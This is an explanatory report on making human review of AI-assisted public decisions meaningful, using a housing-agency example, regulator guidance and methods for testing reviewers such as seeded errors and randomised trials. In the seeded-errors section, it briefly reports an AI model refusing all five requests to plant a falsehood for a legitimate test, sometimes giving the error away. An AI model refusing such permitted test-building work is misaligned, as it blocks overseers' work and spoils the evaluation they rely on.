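Two data protection authorities have published more practical advice. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. Its paper *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) adopts four conditions for effective oversight from earlier research: the reviewer needs a way to intervene, enough information to judge the output, real freedom to override it, and the intention to protect the people affected. The EDPS adds that if staff rely heavily on recommendations,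 the organisation should presume that the system is making the decisions and set up its oversight accordingly. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) turns this advice into a self-assessment for EU institutions, which other organisations could also use. It does not test legal compliance.

The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, issued a consultation draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), in March. It published the final guidance on 23 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. The authority's announcement, *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), lists time pressure and an unclear system among the things that can affect a reviewer's decision. The draft is particularly good on ordinary office arrangements, such as a daily quota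 or the order of items on a screen.

### Choosing and training the reviewer

A housing reviewer has to understand both the housing rules and the tool. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests asking whether reviewers could make the decision without the algorithm, whether they know how often it is wrong, and whether they can say how its output would change if the facts changed. People who know both subjects well may be rare, so the authority also suggests a team in which caseworkers make the decisions about people and colleagues with technical knowledge assess the algorithm.

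Reviewers need to be able to use their formal authority in practice. In one of the Dutch examples, a manager receives an alert about an underperforming employee and sees at once that the system has linked it to the wrong person, but nobody has shown the manager how to correct the system. At the housing agency, a reviewer might have the power to override a "not urgent" label but not to book a room.

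Training should show reviewers how the tool fails. The EDPS cites research in which people who saw a system fail during training showed less automation bias afterwards. The housing agency could train reviewers on a file where the tool translated "locked out" as "moved out", and on another where the summary left out the insulin. Some courts may also require training. According to the Dutch draft, an Austrian administrative court ruled that an organisation must train and instruct its reviewers not to adopt an algorithm's results uncritically.

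A seven-hour training day for seven reviewers takes 49 staff hours, enough for 98 half-hour reviews. The usual mistake is to train reviewers once and not retrain them when the supplier changes the tool. Under the EDPS checklist, organisations should re-evaluate their oversight procedure after every system update, because a change in the system's logic can make earlier training obsolete. They should also periodically test how staff decide without the tool, which would help new reviewers learn the job as well as how to check the software.

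### Judging first and seeing the output second

The agency can set its software to hide the AI's summary, score and draft letter until the reviewer has read the application and recorded a provisional decision. The reviewer then compares that decision with the AI output and returns to the documents if the two differ.

The main argument for this order is that it avoids anchoring. It also makes agreement between the reviewer and the tool more informative. Suppose the tool's recommendation is right for 80% of the 2,000 files, and reviewers working alone are right for 85%. If their mistakes are unrelated, the results are:

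| | Tool right | Tool wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer right | 1,360 files | 340 files |
| Reviewer wrong | 240 files | 60 files |

A reviewer makes 400 mistakes by accepting every recommendation and 300 by always keeping their first view. The reviewer and the tool disagree on 580 files. If the reviewer took a second look at these files and decided them all correctly, only the 60 mistakes that the reviewer and the tool share would remain. Spending ten minutes on each disagreement would take about 97 hours.

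This is the best case, because reviewers and tools often find the same files difficult. But it shows why reviewers should not automatically accept or dismiss the tool's answer. The Douglas County caseworkers, who also judged first, changed only two decisions after seeing a score. They may have been right to keep the rest, but reviewers who never change their minds would miss all 240 cases in which the tool could have corrected them.

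There is still little evidence that casework improves when staff make their own judgement before seeing the AI's. The EDPS reports that some radiology workflows encourage doctors to do this, which it says can reduce automation bias, and it suggests the same order for other tasks that are not time-sensitive. But in research by Recchia and colleagues, people who recorded their confidence before seeing an AI answer still grew more confident in wrong answers after seeing it. Recording a first view lets an organisation see this shift but may not prevent it.

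A summary can't save reading time if the reviewer sees it only after reading the file. Staff in the Home Office's asylum pilot, for example, would probably lose much of the 23 minutes they reported saving on each transcript. An agency that can't spare the time to do this for every file could do it for likely refusals or for a regular sample. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests having reviewers make several decisions before they see any input from the algorithm and then comparing the results, a technique called *cognitive forcing*.

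Reviewers can get around the procedure by typing "to be confirmed" to unlock the AI output. Asking them for a provisional outcome and the page that best supports it makes this harder.

Translation is an exception, since a reviewer who does not read Portuguese needs the AI's version of the woman's letter before they can form a view. The agency could show the original beside the translation and have a Portuguese speaker check any sentence the decision depends on.

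#### Hiding the score

A reviewer deciding whether a woman needs a room tonight does not need to know that her file scored 41. The agency needs the score to choose and order files, but can keep it off the reviewer's screen, as DWP does with its benefit fraud algorithm. Hiding the score does mean that reviewers lose some real information.

Reviewers may still guess the score from the file's place in the queue, so the agency could shuffle each day's files before handing them out. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens also suggests mixing in randomly chosen people whom the algorithm did not select. The authority warns that even working through a list alphabetically by town may make someone from Amsterdam more likely to face further investigation than someone from Zoetermeer.

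If the agency does show reviewers a score, a neutral design gives them a better chance of judging the evidence fairly. In a fraud system, a red number can imply that someone has committed fraud.

#### Prompts that force reflection

A prompt can make a reviewer pause before accepting an output. The housing software could ask, "Where will this person sleep tonight, and which page shows this?" and "Does anyone in the household need medicine or equipment they cannot reach?" The second question would probably have led a careful reviewer to the doctor's letter. "Have you considered all the evidence?" is a poor prompt because a reviewer can tick "yes" without opening anything.

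Answering two such questions might take 30 seconds per file, or about 17 hours for 2,000 files. The questions usually fail because a reviewer who answers them 70 times a day soon stops thinking about them. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens therefore suggests varying how the system presents its output, such as by naming particular risks instead of giving one overall score, but warns that a different presentation may lead to a different decision. The agency could safely vary the order of its questions, but showing scores for only some applicants could treat them unequally.

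### Showing sources, uncertainty and limits

Once reviewers see the AI output, they need a quick way to check it, such as links to the source pages and a list of the pages a summary does not cite.

The EDPS checklist also includes displaying a confidence score with each output, which is the system's estimate of how likely that output is to be right. This can be useful for a classification, such as whether a scan is a bank statement, if someone has checked that the scores match how often the system is right. It is less useful for a summary, because every sentence may score very highly even if the tool missed the second page of a letter.

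Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens points out that a risk score of 0.5 means little to a reviewer who does not know what produced it or how it compares with other scores. A statement such as "Staff found that 12 of the last 100 files with this score were urgent" is easier to use, but an agency can write this only for scores whose files its staff have reviewed.

Warnings about the software's known limits should appear on the files they affect. A warning about poor Portuguese translation belongs on the woman's file, but if the software puts it on all 10,000 files, reviewers will learn to ignore it. Reviewers also have limited time for each file, and extra information can make the important parts harder to find.

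#### When explanations make reliance worse

An explanation gives the reasons for an output, or at least the factors that most affected it. Seeing these may not help a reviewer notice when the output is wrong. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments for patients described in short written cases. Some cases came with machine learning recommendations and various forms of explanation. When a recommendation was wrong and came with a limited but easily understood explanation, the clinicians chose the right treatment significantly less often.

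Other research that the EDPS cites found that explanations can reduce automation bias, and that people value them most when the task is hard, the explanation is simple and they have an incentive to get the answer right. The results conflict less if we separate explanations that make an answer easier to check from those that only make it easier to believe. "Not urgent, because the applicant has somewhere to stay" is clear and plausible, and gives a busy reviewer a reason to stop reading. "Not urgent: relies on page 1 of the application, which mentions a friend's sofa; does not use the doctor's letter" directs the reviewer to the page and the letter to check.

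The EDPS checklist asks for a plain-language summary of either the system's logic or the reasoning behind each decision. Before showing these explanations to staff, an organisation following the checklist should test them on wrong outputs as well as right ones. It should also check whether the explanation reflects how the system produced the output, because a language model can write a convincing reason for a score afterwards, even if that reason had little to do with the score.

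### Reasons for agreeing as well as overriding

When staff have to give a reason only for overriding the system, agreeing with it is quicker and safer for them. If the agency allows six minutes per file and writing a reason takes three, staff who override the system have half the time left to review the file.

Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens expects training to prepare reviewers to justify both accepting and rejecting an outcome. The housing agency could ask for one sentence and a page reference in either case. A note such as "Agree, not urgent: hotel booked until the 12th, receipt on page 3" shows that the reviewer found a relevant fact, whereas "Agree with assessment" could be written without reading the file. At a minute per file, writing reasons for all 2,000 decisions would take about 33 hours.

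The most common failure is that the reviewer did not write the stated reason. Staff may paste in a sentence from the AI draft, or the software may fill in the reason box for them. An agency that wants evidence of the reviewer's thinking should leave the box empty and let the tool improve the wording only after the reviewer has written something.

### The time budget

At 30 minutes per file, reviewing 2,000 files takes 1,000 hours a month, or about seven full-time reviewers. At six minutes it takes 200 hours, which one or two people could manage. This is one way the agency might spend the time:

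| Check | 30-minute review | 6-minute review |
|---|---|---|
| Read the application | 4 minutes | 1 minute |
| Read every attached document | 11 minutes | – |
| Write a provisional decision and reason | 3 minutes | – |
| Read the AI summary, score and draft letter | 2 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Compare them with the documents, including uncited pages | 4 minutes | – |
| Phone the applicant or check a doubtful translation | 3 minutes | – |
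| Write the final reason and correct the letter | 3 minutes | 2 minutes |

The shorter review skips every step that could have revealed the insulin if the summary had missed it. The reviewer spends half the time on the AI output and never opens the doctor's letter. Yet the agency's written procedure might look the same for both reviews, with a trained reviewer, full access to the file and an override button.

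Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens gives no ideal review time because the time needed depends on the decision. It recommends timing reviewers in a trial before the system goes live, and warns against setting a minimum number of decisions per day. Under the EDPS checklist, each shift should have a maximum workload. In a seven-hour day without breaks, a housing reviewer could complete 14 half-hour reviews or 70 six-minute ones.

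Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and issued debt notices when the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but according to the EDPS, many processed them without proper review, partly because internal targets put the number of notices issued ahead of their accuracy.

Checking too many outputs too quickly is also unpleasant. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked psychologists and computer scientists to check how an AI had graded 82 exam answers in 20 minutes, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's weaknesses or concentrate on borderline grades. That is a sensible way to find errors in exam marking, but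 in an office that makes decisions about people, it would leave the files staff didn't select without a real reviewer.

#### Spending the hours differently

The agency does not have to spend the same time on every file. A reviewer who finds the insulin after six minutes can book a room and stop, but one who is about to refuse should keep reading. If reviewers recognised all 700 urgent files among the 2,000 within six minutes and spent 30 minutes on each of the other 1,300, the review would take 720 hours instead of 1,000. However, stopping early would mean the agency caught fewer unnecessary bookings.

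The agency could also use the 1,000 hours to review all 10,000 applications for six minutes each. Half-hour reviews of the top 2,000 files can find at most 700 of the 1,000 urgent cases, so six-minute reviews of every file would find more if they caught over 70% of the urgent cases. That might be possible if reviewers spent the time on the documents instead of the AI summary. Six minutes may not be enough for meaningful involvement in a complicated case, but it gives the applicant a better chance than if nobody opens the file.

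Staff can use the time AI saves on drafting to review each file for longer. The Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026) reports on a pilot in Swindon, where an AI tool cut the average time to write up a care assessment from four hours to one and a half. A council with similar results could spend 30 minutes checking each write-up and still save two hours. The figures cover time, not accuracy, so they don't show how much checking the write-ups need.

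### When to use a second reviewer

The EU AI Act requires two people to separately confirm a result only for certain remote biometric identification systems, with exceptions. The EDPS checklist calls for more than one person to oversee decisions with legal effects or a high impact on someone's rights, which would include housing refusals.

The EDPS paper explains that the second person can work in sequence or in parallel. In sequence, they see the first reviewer's decision and confirm or challenge it. This gives them something specific to check but may bias them towards that decision. In parallel, each person judges the file without knowing the other's answer.

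Suppose each reviewer misses 40% of the tool's dangerous mistakes. If their errors are unrelated, two reviewers would both miss only 16%. But if both read the same summary and neither opens the doctor's letter, they will tend to miss the same mistakes, and the share they both miss could stay close to 40%. A second reviewer is therefore most useful when they start from the source documents.

A parallel half-hour review of every file would take another 1,000 hours, or 650 if limited to the 1,300 likely refusals. If the agency can't spare the staff time for either, giving one reviewer enough time is probably better than having two people spend six minutes each on the same summary. Two reviewers may also each rely on the other to read the file properly.

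The agency also needs a rule for disagreements. The checklist calls for a documented tie-break, with escalation to senior managers where necessary, including when a person disagrees with a highly confident system. When the housing reviewers disagree about whether someone has a safe place to sleep, the agency could book the room for one night while a third person decides.

### Protecting staff who override

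Poland's public employment service used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much help they received. Advisers could change a person's category but rarely did, and the two regulators' accounts of the scheme help explain why.

According to the EDPS, advisers had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidelines on overriding the system. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens adds that a staff handbook told advisers the system recorded every change. One adviser recalled that a trainer who had helped design the tool warned them not to correct categories "because the Ministry will check it".

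An override button could not solve this problem, because advisers also needed to know that a reasonable correction would not count against them, even if it later proved wrong. The Dutch authority distinguishes this protection from a lack of accountability. An organisation can still check the quality of reviewers' work and deal with careless decisions, but it should not punish someone for an honest mistake made when overriding the algorithm.

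The housing agency's managers could start by questioning reviewers who follow the tool's advice and refuse a room as often as they question those who override it and book one. They should also keep the monthly cost of emergency rooms out of individual staff appraisals. Protecting reviewers in this way will cost the agency money, because some overrides will be wrong and will provide rooms that people did not need.

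Reviewers may notice a problem that affects several files, such as the same mistranslation in a run of Portuguese applications. The EDPS checklist calls for "stop-the-line" authority, which lets staff halt the whole system without risk of reprisal if they suspect a systemic fault. Few reviewers are likely to use it if stopping the tool would leave 10,000 applications unsorted and no plan for handling them. The agency therefore needs a fallback, even if it is only a lottery and a keyword search for urgent cases.

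The checklist also suggests using override frequency as a performance indicator. Override frequency is useful for noticing change across a whole office, but it is risky as a target for individuals, because reviewers who must override 5% of files will override that many whether or not the files warrant it.

### Recording what the reviewer read and changed

A useful record lets someone who was not there reconstruct the review. For the locked-out woman, it might contain:

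- *Opened before deciding:* application, tenancy agreement, text messages, doctor's letter (both pages). Bank statements not opened.
- *Provisional decision:* room tonight. Insulin locked in flat, doctor's letter, page 2.
- *AI output shown afterwards:* "not urgent", with a draft letter offering an appointment.
- *Final decision:* room tonight. The summary omits where the insulin is.
- *Changes:* draft letter discarded, summary corrected.

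Software can log most of the first and third items automatically, so the main extra work is the reviewer's writing. A log showing that a page was never opened is good evidence that nobody read it, though opening a page doesn't prove that someone did. Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep the automatically generated logs under their control for at least six months. Those logs may record what the tool produced but not what the reviewer looked at, so the agency should check what they cover before buying.

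Without such records, an organisation may be unable to defend a review it did carry out. The Dutch authority has told the country's tax administration that people were not always meaningfully involved after its tools selected a case, or that the administration could not yet show that they were.

Staff may fear such records, as the Polish advisers did. An agency can reduce this fear by logging agreements in as much detail as disagreements, telling staff who will see the logs, and using them first to find faults in the tool. It should also limit what it collects, because a minute-by-minute record of page views is also personal data about the reviewer.

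### Whether review rules can make a flawed tool acceptable

Everything so far assumes that a good enough procedure can make human review work. Ben Green disputes this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, revised 2022). He surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and found two flaws in them.

The first problem is that people generally cannot do what the policies ask of them. They are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong, and explanations and training do not reliably fix this. The second problem is that if oversight does not work but everyone believes it does, governments have a reason to adopt tools they would otherwise have to reject. It also shifts blame to the reviewer. When the housing tool misses the insulin, the supplier can say that it only gave advice, and the agency can say that the trained reviewer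 named on the file made the decision, even though that reviewer had six minutes and no say in buying the tool.

Green proposes that governments rely mainly on *institutional oversight*, which has two stages. First, an agency must justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and show evidence that its planned human oversight works. Then the public must be able to review and approve that justification democratically before the agency adopts the tool.

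Recent guidance accepts much of this criticism. The EDPS checklist says that organisations should fix the underlying problems before using a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm. The EDPS's 2025 paper also presents the legal scholar Johann Laux's proposal for "institutionalised distrust", which means designing oversight on the assumption that reviewers may be wrong or biased. Among other things, Laux would have organisations justify their systems in detailed reports, rotate people out of oversight roles, and publish the results of tests of human oversight.

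*Samenvatting Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025), the summary of responses to the Dutch consultation, reports that several respondents asked how an organisation could keep the reviewer from being held responsible for the whole process. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens draft had already said that responsibility should not lie with the reviewer alone, and warned that human intervention can become "a band-aid on a process that is already fundamentally broken". The EDPS recommends investigating the causes of a failure before blaming anyone. After a missed insulin case, the agency would ask why the AI's summary of the file omitted the page, why nothing drew attention to it, and who decided that six minutes was enough.

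Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, offer the most developed reply. They agree that oversight is sometimes beyond human ability, and that poor designs give people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. They propose dividing oversight into at least three layers. Real-time overseers correct individual outputs, systemic overseers look for patterns and can have the tool retrained or redesigned, and compliance overseers enforce legal and contractual duties. They judge oversight by whether it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, so involving a person does not count as success in itself.

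This makes the reviewer's job more realistic. A housing reviewer can spot one missing letter, but only someone looking at hundreds of files can see that the tool regularly skips second pages. However, none of the three layers gives the public a say before the agency adopts the tool. Green's proposal does, and that part of it would do the most to stop a bad purchase.

Green's first claim is too strong as a general rule, because the hotline staff in Allegheny County showed that experienced people with good independent information can correct a tool. But the same staff might have done much worse with only a summary and six minutes, which supports his demand for evidence about each arrangement.

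Waiting for public approval can also do harm. The invented ranking sends reviewers 500 more urgent files a month than a lottery would, so a six-month approval process could leave about 3,000 additional urgent applications unreviewed. A short, supervised trial with a fixed end date would be a reasonable compromise for a tool like this. Such a trial would be harder to justify for a tool that selects people for benefit cuts, because delay there mostly protects the people affected.

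To meet Green's first requirement, the housing agency would have to explain why it needs the score, how many minutes reviewers get, and what proportion of the tool's serious mistakes they catch in that time. It could answer the first two from its own plans, but it would have to test its reviewers to answer the third.

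## Testing whether staff review works

The housing agency still doesn't know what share of the tool's serious mistakes its reviewers catch. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to check human oversight. An auditor can use a checklist to confirm, for instance, that reviewers have had training and that the system has a stop button. This is easier, but an office could pass even if its reviewers never catch a mistake. The auditor can instead test whether reviewers notice wrong outputs and override them, which takes more time and some skill in running studies.

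Many organisations already know what share of AI outputs their staff override. In its audit toolkit *Human review*, the ICO asks organisations to log overrides and the reasons for them. The log is worth keeping, but the override rate is easy to misread.

### What an override rate leaves out

Suppose the agency's reviewers override the tool in 100 of 2,000 files, or 5%. That could happen in either of these offices:

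| | Accurate tool, attentive staff | Weaker tool, inattentive staff |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs that staff override (hits) | 90 of 100 (90%) | 60 of 400 (15%) |
| Right outputs that staff override (false alarms) | 10 of 1,900 (0.5%) | 40 of 1,600 (2.5%) |
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Wrong decisions after review | 20 | 380 |

*Hits* and *false alarms* come from signal detection theory, a way to measure how well people pick out a signal from noise. Here the signal is a mistake by the tool. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring an AI system as a signal detection task. An organisation needs to measure both rates, because a reviewer who overrode every output would have a hit rate of 100%.

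Two standard formulas combine the hit rate *H* and the false-alarm rate *F*:

Sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Criterion: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Sensitivity measures how well reviewers tell wrong outputs from right ones, and zero means they do no better than chance. The criterion measures how reluctant they are to override. The attentive office has a sensitivity of about 3.8 and a criterion of about 0.6, while the inattentive office has a sensitivity of about 0.9 and a criterion of about 1.5. Staff in the inattentive office are therefore worse at spotting mistakes and more reluctant to override. More reading time might help them spot mistakes, and protection for staff who override might make them less reluctant to do so.

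How reluctant reviewers should be depends on the stakes. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper from an institute that is developing a commercial test of AI skills, gives a formula for the best threshold:

β* = [P(right) ÷ P(wrong)] × [(value of accepting a right output + cost of a false alarm) ÷ (value of a hit + cost of a miss)]

A reviewer should override the tool only when the evidence is at least β* times as likely to appear when the output is wrong as when it is right. If the tool is right 95% of the time and all mistakes matter equally, β* is 19. If catching a dangerous refusal matters 50 times as much as leaving a sound output alone, β* falls to 0.38, and the reviewer should override even when the evidence leans slightly towards the tool being right.

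An agency can't calculate hit and false-alarm rates from an override log alone. It also has to establish separately which outputs were wrong.

### Showing the output on some files and withholding it on others

A randomised comparison measures how much the tool changes decisions. The agency could run one like this:

1. Take files that staff will review in full anyway, and randomly choose which ones show the AI's summary, score and draft.
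2. Have reviewers record a decision on every file before any letter goes out.
3. Compare the share of refusals in the two groups.
4. Reveal the withheld outputs and let reviewers reconsider before their decisions take effect.

The tool's influence on refusals is then:

Influence = P(adverse decision | output shown) − P(adverse decision | output withheld)

Suppose reviewers refuse 300 of 1,000 applicants when they see the tool's output and 240 of another 1,000 when they don't. The difference is six percentage points, with a 95% interval of about two to ten points. Because the files that showed the output were chosen at random, the tool is the likely cause. The comparison does not show whether the extra refusals were right. The applicants refused might have had somewhere safe to stay, or they might have needed insulin that the summary didn't mention.

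The tool can change decisions even when the difference in refusal rates is zero. If it turns 60 refusals into offers of a room and 60 offers into refusals, the refusal rate stays the same but the outcome changes for 120 people. The agency can look for such changes with paired blind reviews, in which two reviewers decide the same file separately, one with the tool's output and one without. Reviewers sometimes disagree even without the tool, so the agency also needs some pairs in which neither person sees the output. If reviewers disagree on 15% of files when neither sees the output and on 27% when one does, the tool is probably changing many decisions. This method can understate the tool's influence, because a tool that pulls reviewers towards the same answer also removes some of their ordinary disagreement.

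#### A trial in Colorado

The overall investigation rate is not enough to show whether a risk score changes staff decisions. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a child protection trial in Colorado that randomised whether social workers could see a risk score for 4,681 children over 17 months. Teams of about five people used the usual records in every case and investigated around 30% of reports. Access to the score did not significantly change that share, but teams with access investigated more of the children who later came to harm and fewer of those in better health.

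Grimon and Mills measured harm using statewide hospital records, which the tool's developers did not have. With the score available, an index of hospital visits associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). Admissions for injuries fell by 21%, though that estimate is less certain (p = 0.068). A manager who compared only investigation rates would have concluded that the score made no difference.

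The teams were no more likely to investigate high-scoring children when they could see the score. Grimon and Mills think the score saved the teams effort in looking up family history and directed their attention to what had changed in the family. In this trial, the tool influenced decisions without staff agreeing with it more often, which is another reason not to judge a tool's influence by how often staff override it.

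The trial measured the effect of making the score available. Teams recorded the score in at least 73% of the discussions where they could see it, so the effect of using it may be larger.

#### What to randomise

Grimon and Mills randomised by household, and a family that was reported again stayed in its original group. The housing agency should also keep people who reapply in their original group, or the AI output could be withheld for someone's first application and shown for their next.

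*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) distinguishes trials that randomise individual decisions, decision-makers or whole groups of decision-makers. Randomising files is efficient, but reviewers may learn what the tool tends to flag and start looking for it in files where they can't see the output. The trial would then underestimate the tool's influence. Randomising reviewers avoids this, but in an agency with only seven reviewers, one unusually strict person could distort the result.

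*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) argues that the trial itself can also affect reviewers. Reviewers who know that researchers will compare their decisions may read more carefully for a few weeks. A longer trial gives the novelty time to wear off.

Canada's immigration department (IRCC) checks for agreement instead. IRCC (2023) describes ongoing checks on whether officers reach the same positive eligibility findings as two of its rule-based triage tools, which contain no AI. IRCC also says it routinely checks that results from a newer tool, which handles visitor records, are consistent with applications that receive a full human review. Such checks can catch applicants whom a tool wrongly marked eligible, but they are convincing only if the officers do not know the tool's result.

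### Planting known mistakes

A *seeded error* is a known mistake that someone places in an AI output to see whether reviewers catch it. The housing agency could test its reviewers in five steps:

1. Copy closed files whose correct outcome is settled, and remove details that identify the applicants.
2. Put one serious mistake into the AI output for 60 of them, such as a missing fact, a mistranslation or a wrong recommendation.
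3. Mix these with 240 files whose outputs are sound.
4. Give reviewers their normal screens and time limits.
5. Count the mistakes they catch and the sound outputs they wrongly change.

Before the test, the agency should decide what counts as catching an error. A reviewer who books a room for an applicant because she is pregnant has made a good decision, but hasn't noticed that the summary omits her insulin.

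Suppose reviewers catch 39 of the 60 mistakes, which is 65%. The usual approximation for a 95% interval is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

With *p* = 0.65 and *n* = 60, this gives a range of about 53% to 77% for the true catch rate, so the agency's reviewers probably miss at least a fifth of serious mistakes of these kinds. If they also change 12 of the 240 sound outputs, their false-alarm rate is 5%.

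The average may hide a large difference between types of mistake. Suppose reviewers caught 27 of 30 seeded false statements and 12 of 30 seeded omissions. The total is still 39, but the catch rates are 90% and 40%. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* also recommends including true but surprising statements, so that reviewers can't score well just by objecting to anything odd.

The planted mistakes need careful preparation. When the institute told an AI model to state a falsehood about the test materials, the model refused all five times, and its explanations sometimes gave the planted error away. The institute now uses software to insert the errors after the model has replied. An agency could also have a staff member edit the output by hand.

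#### What seeded errors have revealed so far

Omissions seem to be the hardest errors to catch. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems look for them. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30. Together they caught 93, and the seven they missed were all omissions. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so a system may have done well partly by criticising everything.

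*From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on legal AI, argues that a reviewer can find an omission only by redoing the tool's work. That is a little too pessimistic for case files if the software lists the pages a summary does not cite, though someone still has to read those pages.

How much reviewers can check also affects how many errors they catch. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI model reviewed financial summaries, some of which contained one wrong figure. It caught a third of the errors when it could look up one line of the source accounts, and all of them with nine lookups. The housing agency should therefore test staff under their real time limit. If they normally have six minutes per file, results from a training day with half an hour per file would be weak evidence of how well they review at work.

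These studies tested AI reviewers, so they are useful for designing a test but do not show how many mistakes a caseworker would catch. Published catch rates for caseworkers seem to be scarce. The ICO's toolkit suggests "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information, presumably to see whether reviewers disagree with the AI, but gives no results. The closest evidence from a real office is probably the accidental fault in Allegheny County's child welfare scores.

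Staff may soon use AI to help with this checking. In the institute's trials, a current model corrected every planted error in a draft when it also had the source. If the agency lets reviewers use such a checker at work, they should also have it in the test, so the catch rate will measure the combined performance of reviewer and checker.

A high catch rate in the test may not carry over to ordinary work. One test file in five contains a serious mistake, which will keep reviewers alert, whereas in ordinary work they might see one in a whole day. The test also covers only mistakes that somebody thought of planting.

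### Reviewing a sample of low-ranked files

Nobody reads the 8,000 applications below the agency's cut-off, so neither of the tests above covers them. The agency can draw 400 at random and give each a full review. It should mix them with ordinary work, so that reviewers do not know which files had low scores.

Suppose 15 of the 400 files (3.75%) are urgent. The same rate among all 8,000 would mean about 300 urgent files. The formula above gives an interval of about 1.9% to 5.6%, or roughly 150 to 450 files. If staff found 700 urgent files above the cut-off, the ranking placed about 70% of all urgent files there, and the true figure is probably between 61% and 82%.

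That range is wide, but the agency learns far more from it than it could from the 2,000 files it already reads. The estimate of 300 may be too low, because reviewers will also miss some urgent cases in the sample. The agency also can't use the sample to work out which of the 7,600 unread files are urgent.

Strydom recommends that audit samples draw more heavily on rejected cases, because an accepted case reaches a person who can still correct a mistake. An agency can also concentrate on the files just below the cut-off, where it might expect more errors, as long as it estimates the errors in each group separately. Suppose it reads 200 of the 2,000 files just below the cut-off and finds 12 urgent ones, then reads 200 of the other 6,000 rejected files and finds three. The estimates are 120 and 90, or 210 in total. Treating the 400 files as one sample would give 300, which is far too high.

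#### Benefit advances in Britain

DWP found that its fraud model for Universal Credit advances is about three times better than untargeted checks. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the department compares staff decisions on requests the model marks as high risk with their decisions on a stratified random sample, drawn separately from different groups.

The comparison shows that the model is useful, but not how much fraud it misses. If a model flags 10% of requests and those are three times as likely as average to be fraudulent, it finds only 30% of the fraud. DWP's estimate of total fraud is also uncertain. Beyond the Vote (2026), summarising a letter from DWP to MPs, gives a range of £0 to £60 million for 2024/25 and notes that the department has no formal random enquiry programme for advances.

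The "three times" figure also depends on treating staff decisions as correct, so the comparison is stronger if staff do not know which requests the model flagged.

Random review can both measure how common mistakes are and catch some of them. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated checks on payments in SNAP, the American food benefit. When AI flagged 60% of the errors it could in principle detect, instead of 80%, 17 jurisdictions reached the study's target by reviewing only flagged cases. Adding ordinary review of other cases raised this to 25. These are modelled results, but they suggest that reviewing some unflagged cases protects an organisation when its tool performs worse than expected.

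### Comparing time and edits across score bands

Software logs can show whether reviewers treat high- and low-scoring files differently. For each band, the agency could work out:

- the median review time, which a few screens left open over lunch will not distort
- the share of files that staff close in under 30 seconds
- the share in which they open every attached document
- how often they change a fact, a reason or the outcome, leaving out changes of style.

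Suppose reviewers spend a median of nine minutes on files the tool marks red, or most urgent, and make substantive changes to 12% of them. They spend a median of 40 seconds on green files and make substantive changes to almost none. The agency should suspect that the label is determining the outcome of green cases. The ICO found a similar problem when managers only glanced at low-scoring job candidates, though it reported no review times.

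The difference may have another cause, such as green files being shorter or coming mostly from people who have already found a room. The agency can separate the effect of the label from that of the file by comparing files just either side of the boundary. If the red band starts at 60 points, files scoring 59 and 60 should be much alike. A jump in reading time from four minutes to nine between those scores would suggest that reviewers are responding to the colour.

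Timing reviews is the easiest test to run because the data may already exist, but it provides the weakest evidence of good review. A reviewer can leave a letter open for ten minutes without reading it, or find the decisive page within a minute. Short times are a reason to test those files with seeded errors.

### Protecting people during a test

No applicant should lose anything because of a planted mistake. It is safest to test with copies of closed files, and the test system should not be able to send letters or change payments. If an organisation wants to plant errors in live work, someone who knows about each error has to intercept the file before the decision takes effect. When an applicant needs a room tonight, even a short delay could do harm, so the housing agency should use only copies.

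Withholding an output can also hurt someone if the output would have alerted staff to a danger. The Colorado teams could still look up nearly all the information behind the score. The housing agency should likewise withhold outputs only where reviewers have the whole file and time to read it. It should leave warnings about suicide or domestic abuse switched on for everyone. If the low-ranked sample turns up an urgent case, staff should help that person at once, without waiting for the audit to finish.

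Reviewers should know that they are tested, but not which files are tests. If an agency disciplines them for missing a seeded error, they will object to everything, and the false-alarm rate will rise.

#### Deciding what the right answer was

Hits and false alarms can be counted only if someone knows which outputs were wrong. The file can settle whether a summary omits a person's insulin, but whether a friend's sofa counts as a safe place to stay is a matter of judgement. For judgements like this, the agency needs at least two assessors who did not buy the tool or manage the reviewers. They need to decide each file without seeing the AI output or each other's answers.

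If the assessors agree on 270 of 300 files, the agency can calculate error rates on those 270. It should report the other 30 separately, since leaving them out makes the test easier than real work. Some questions may never have an agreed answer. Langer and colleagues point out that fairness has several definitions and no system can satisfy them all at once.

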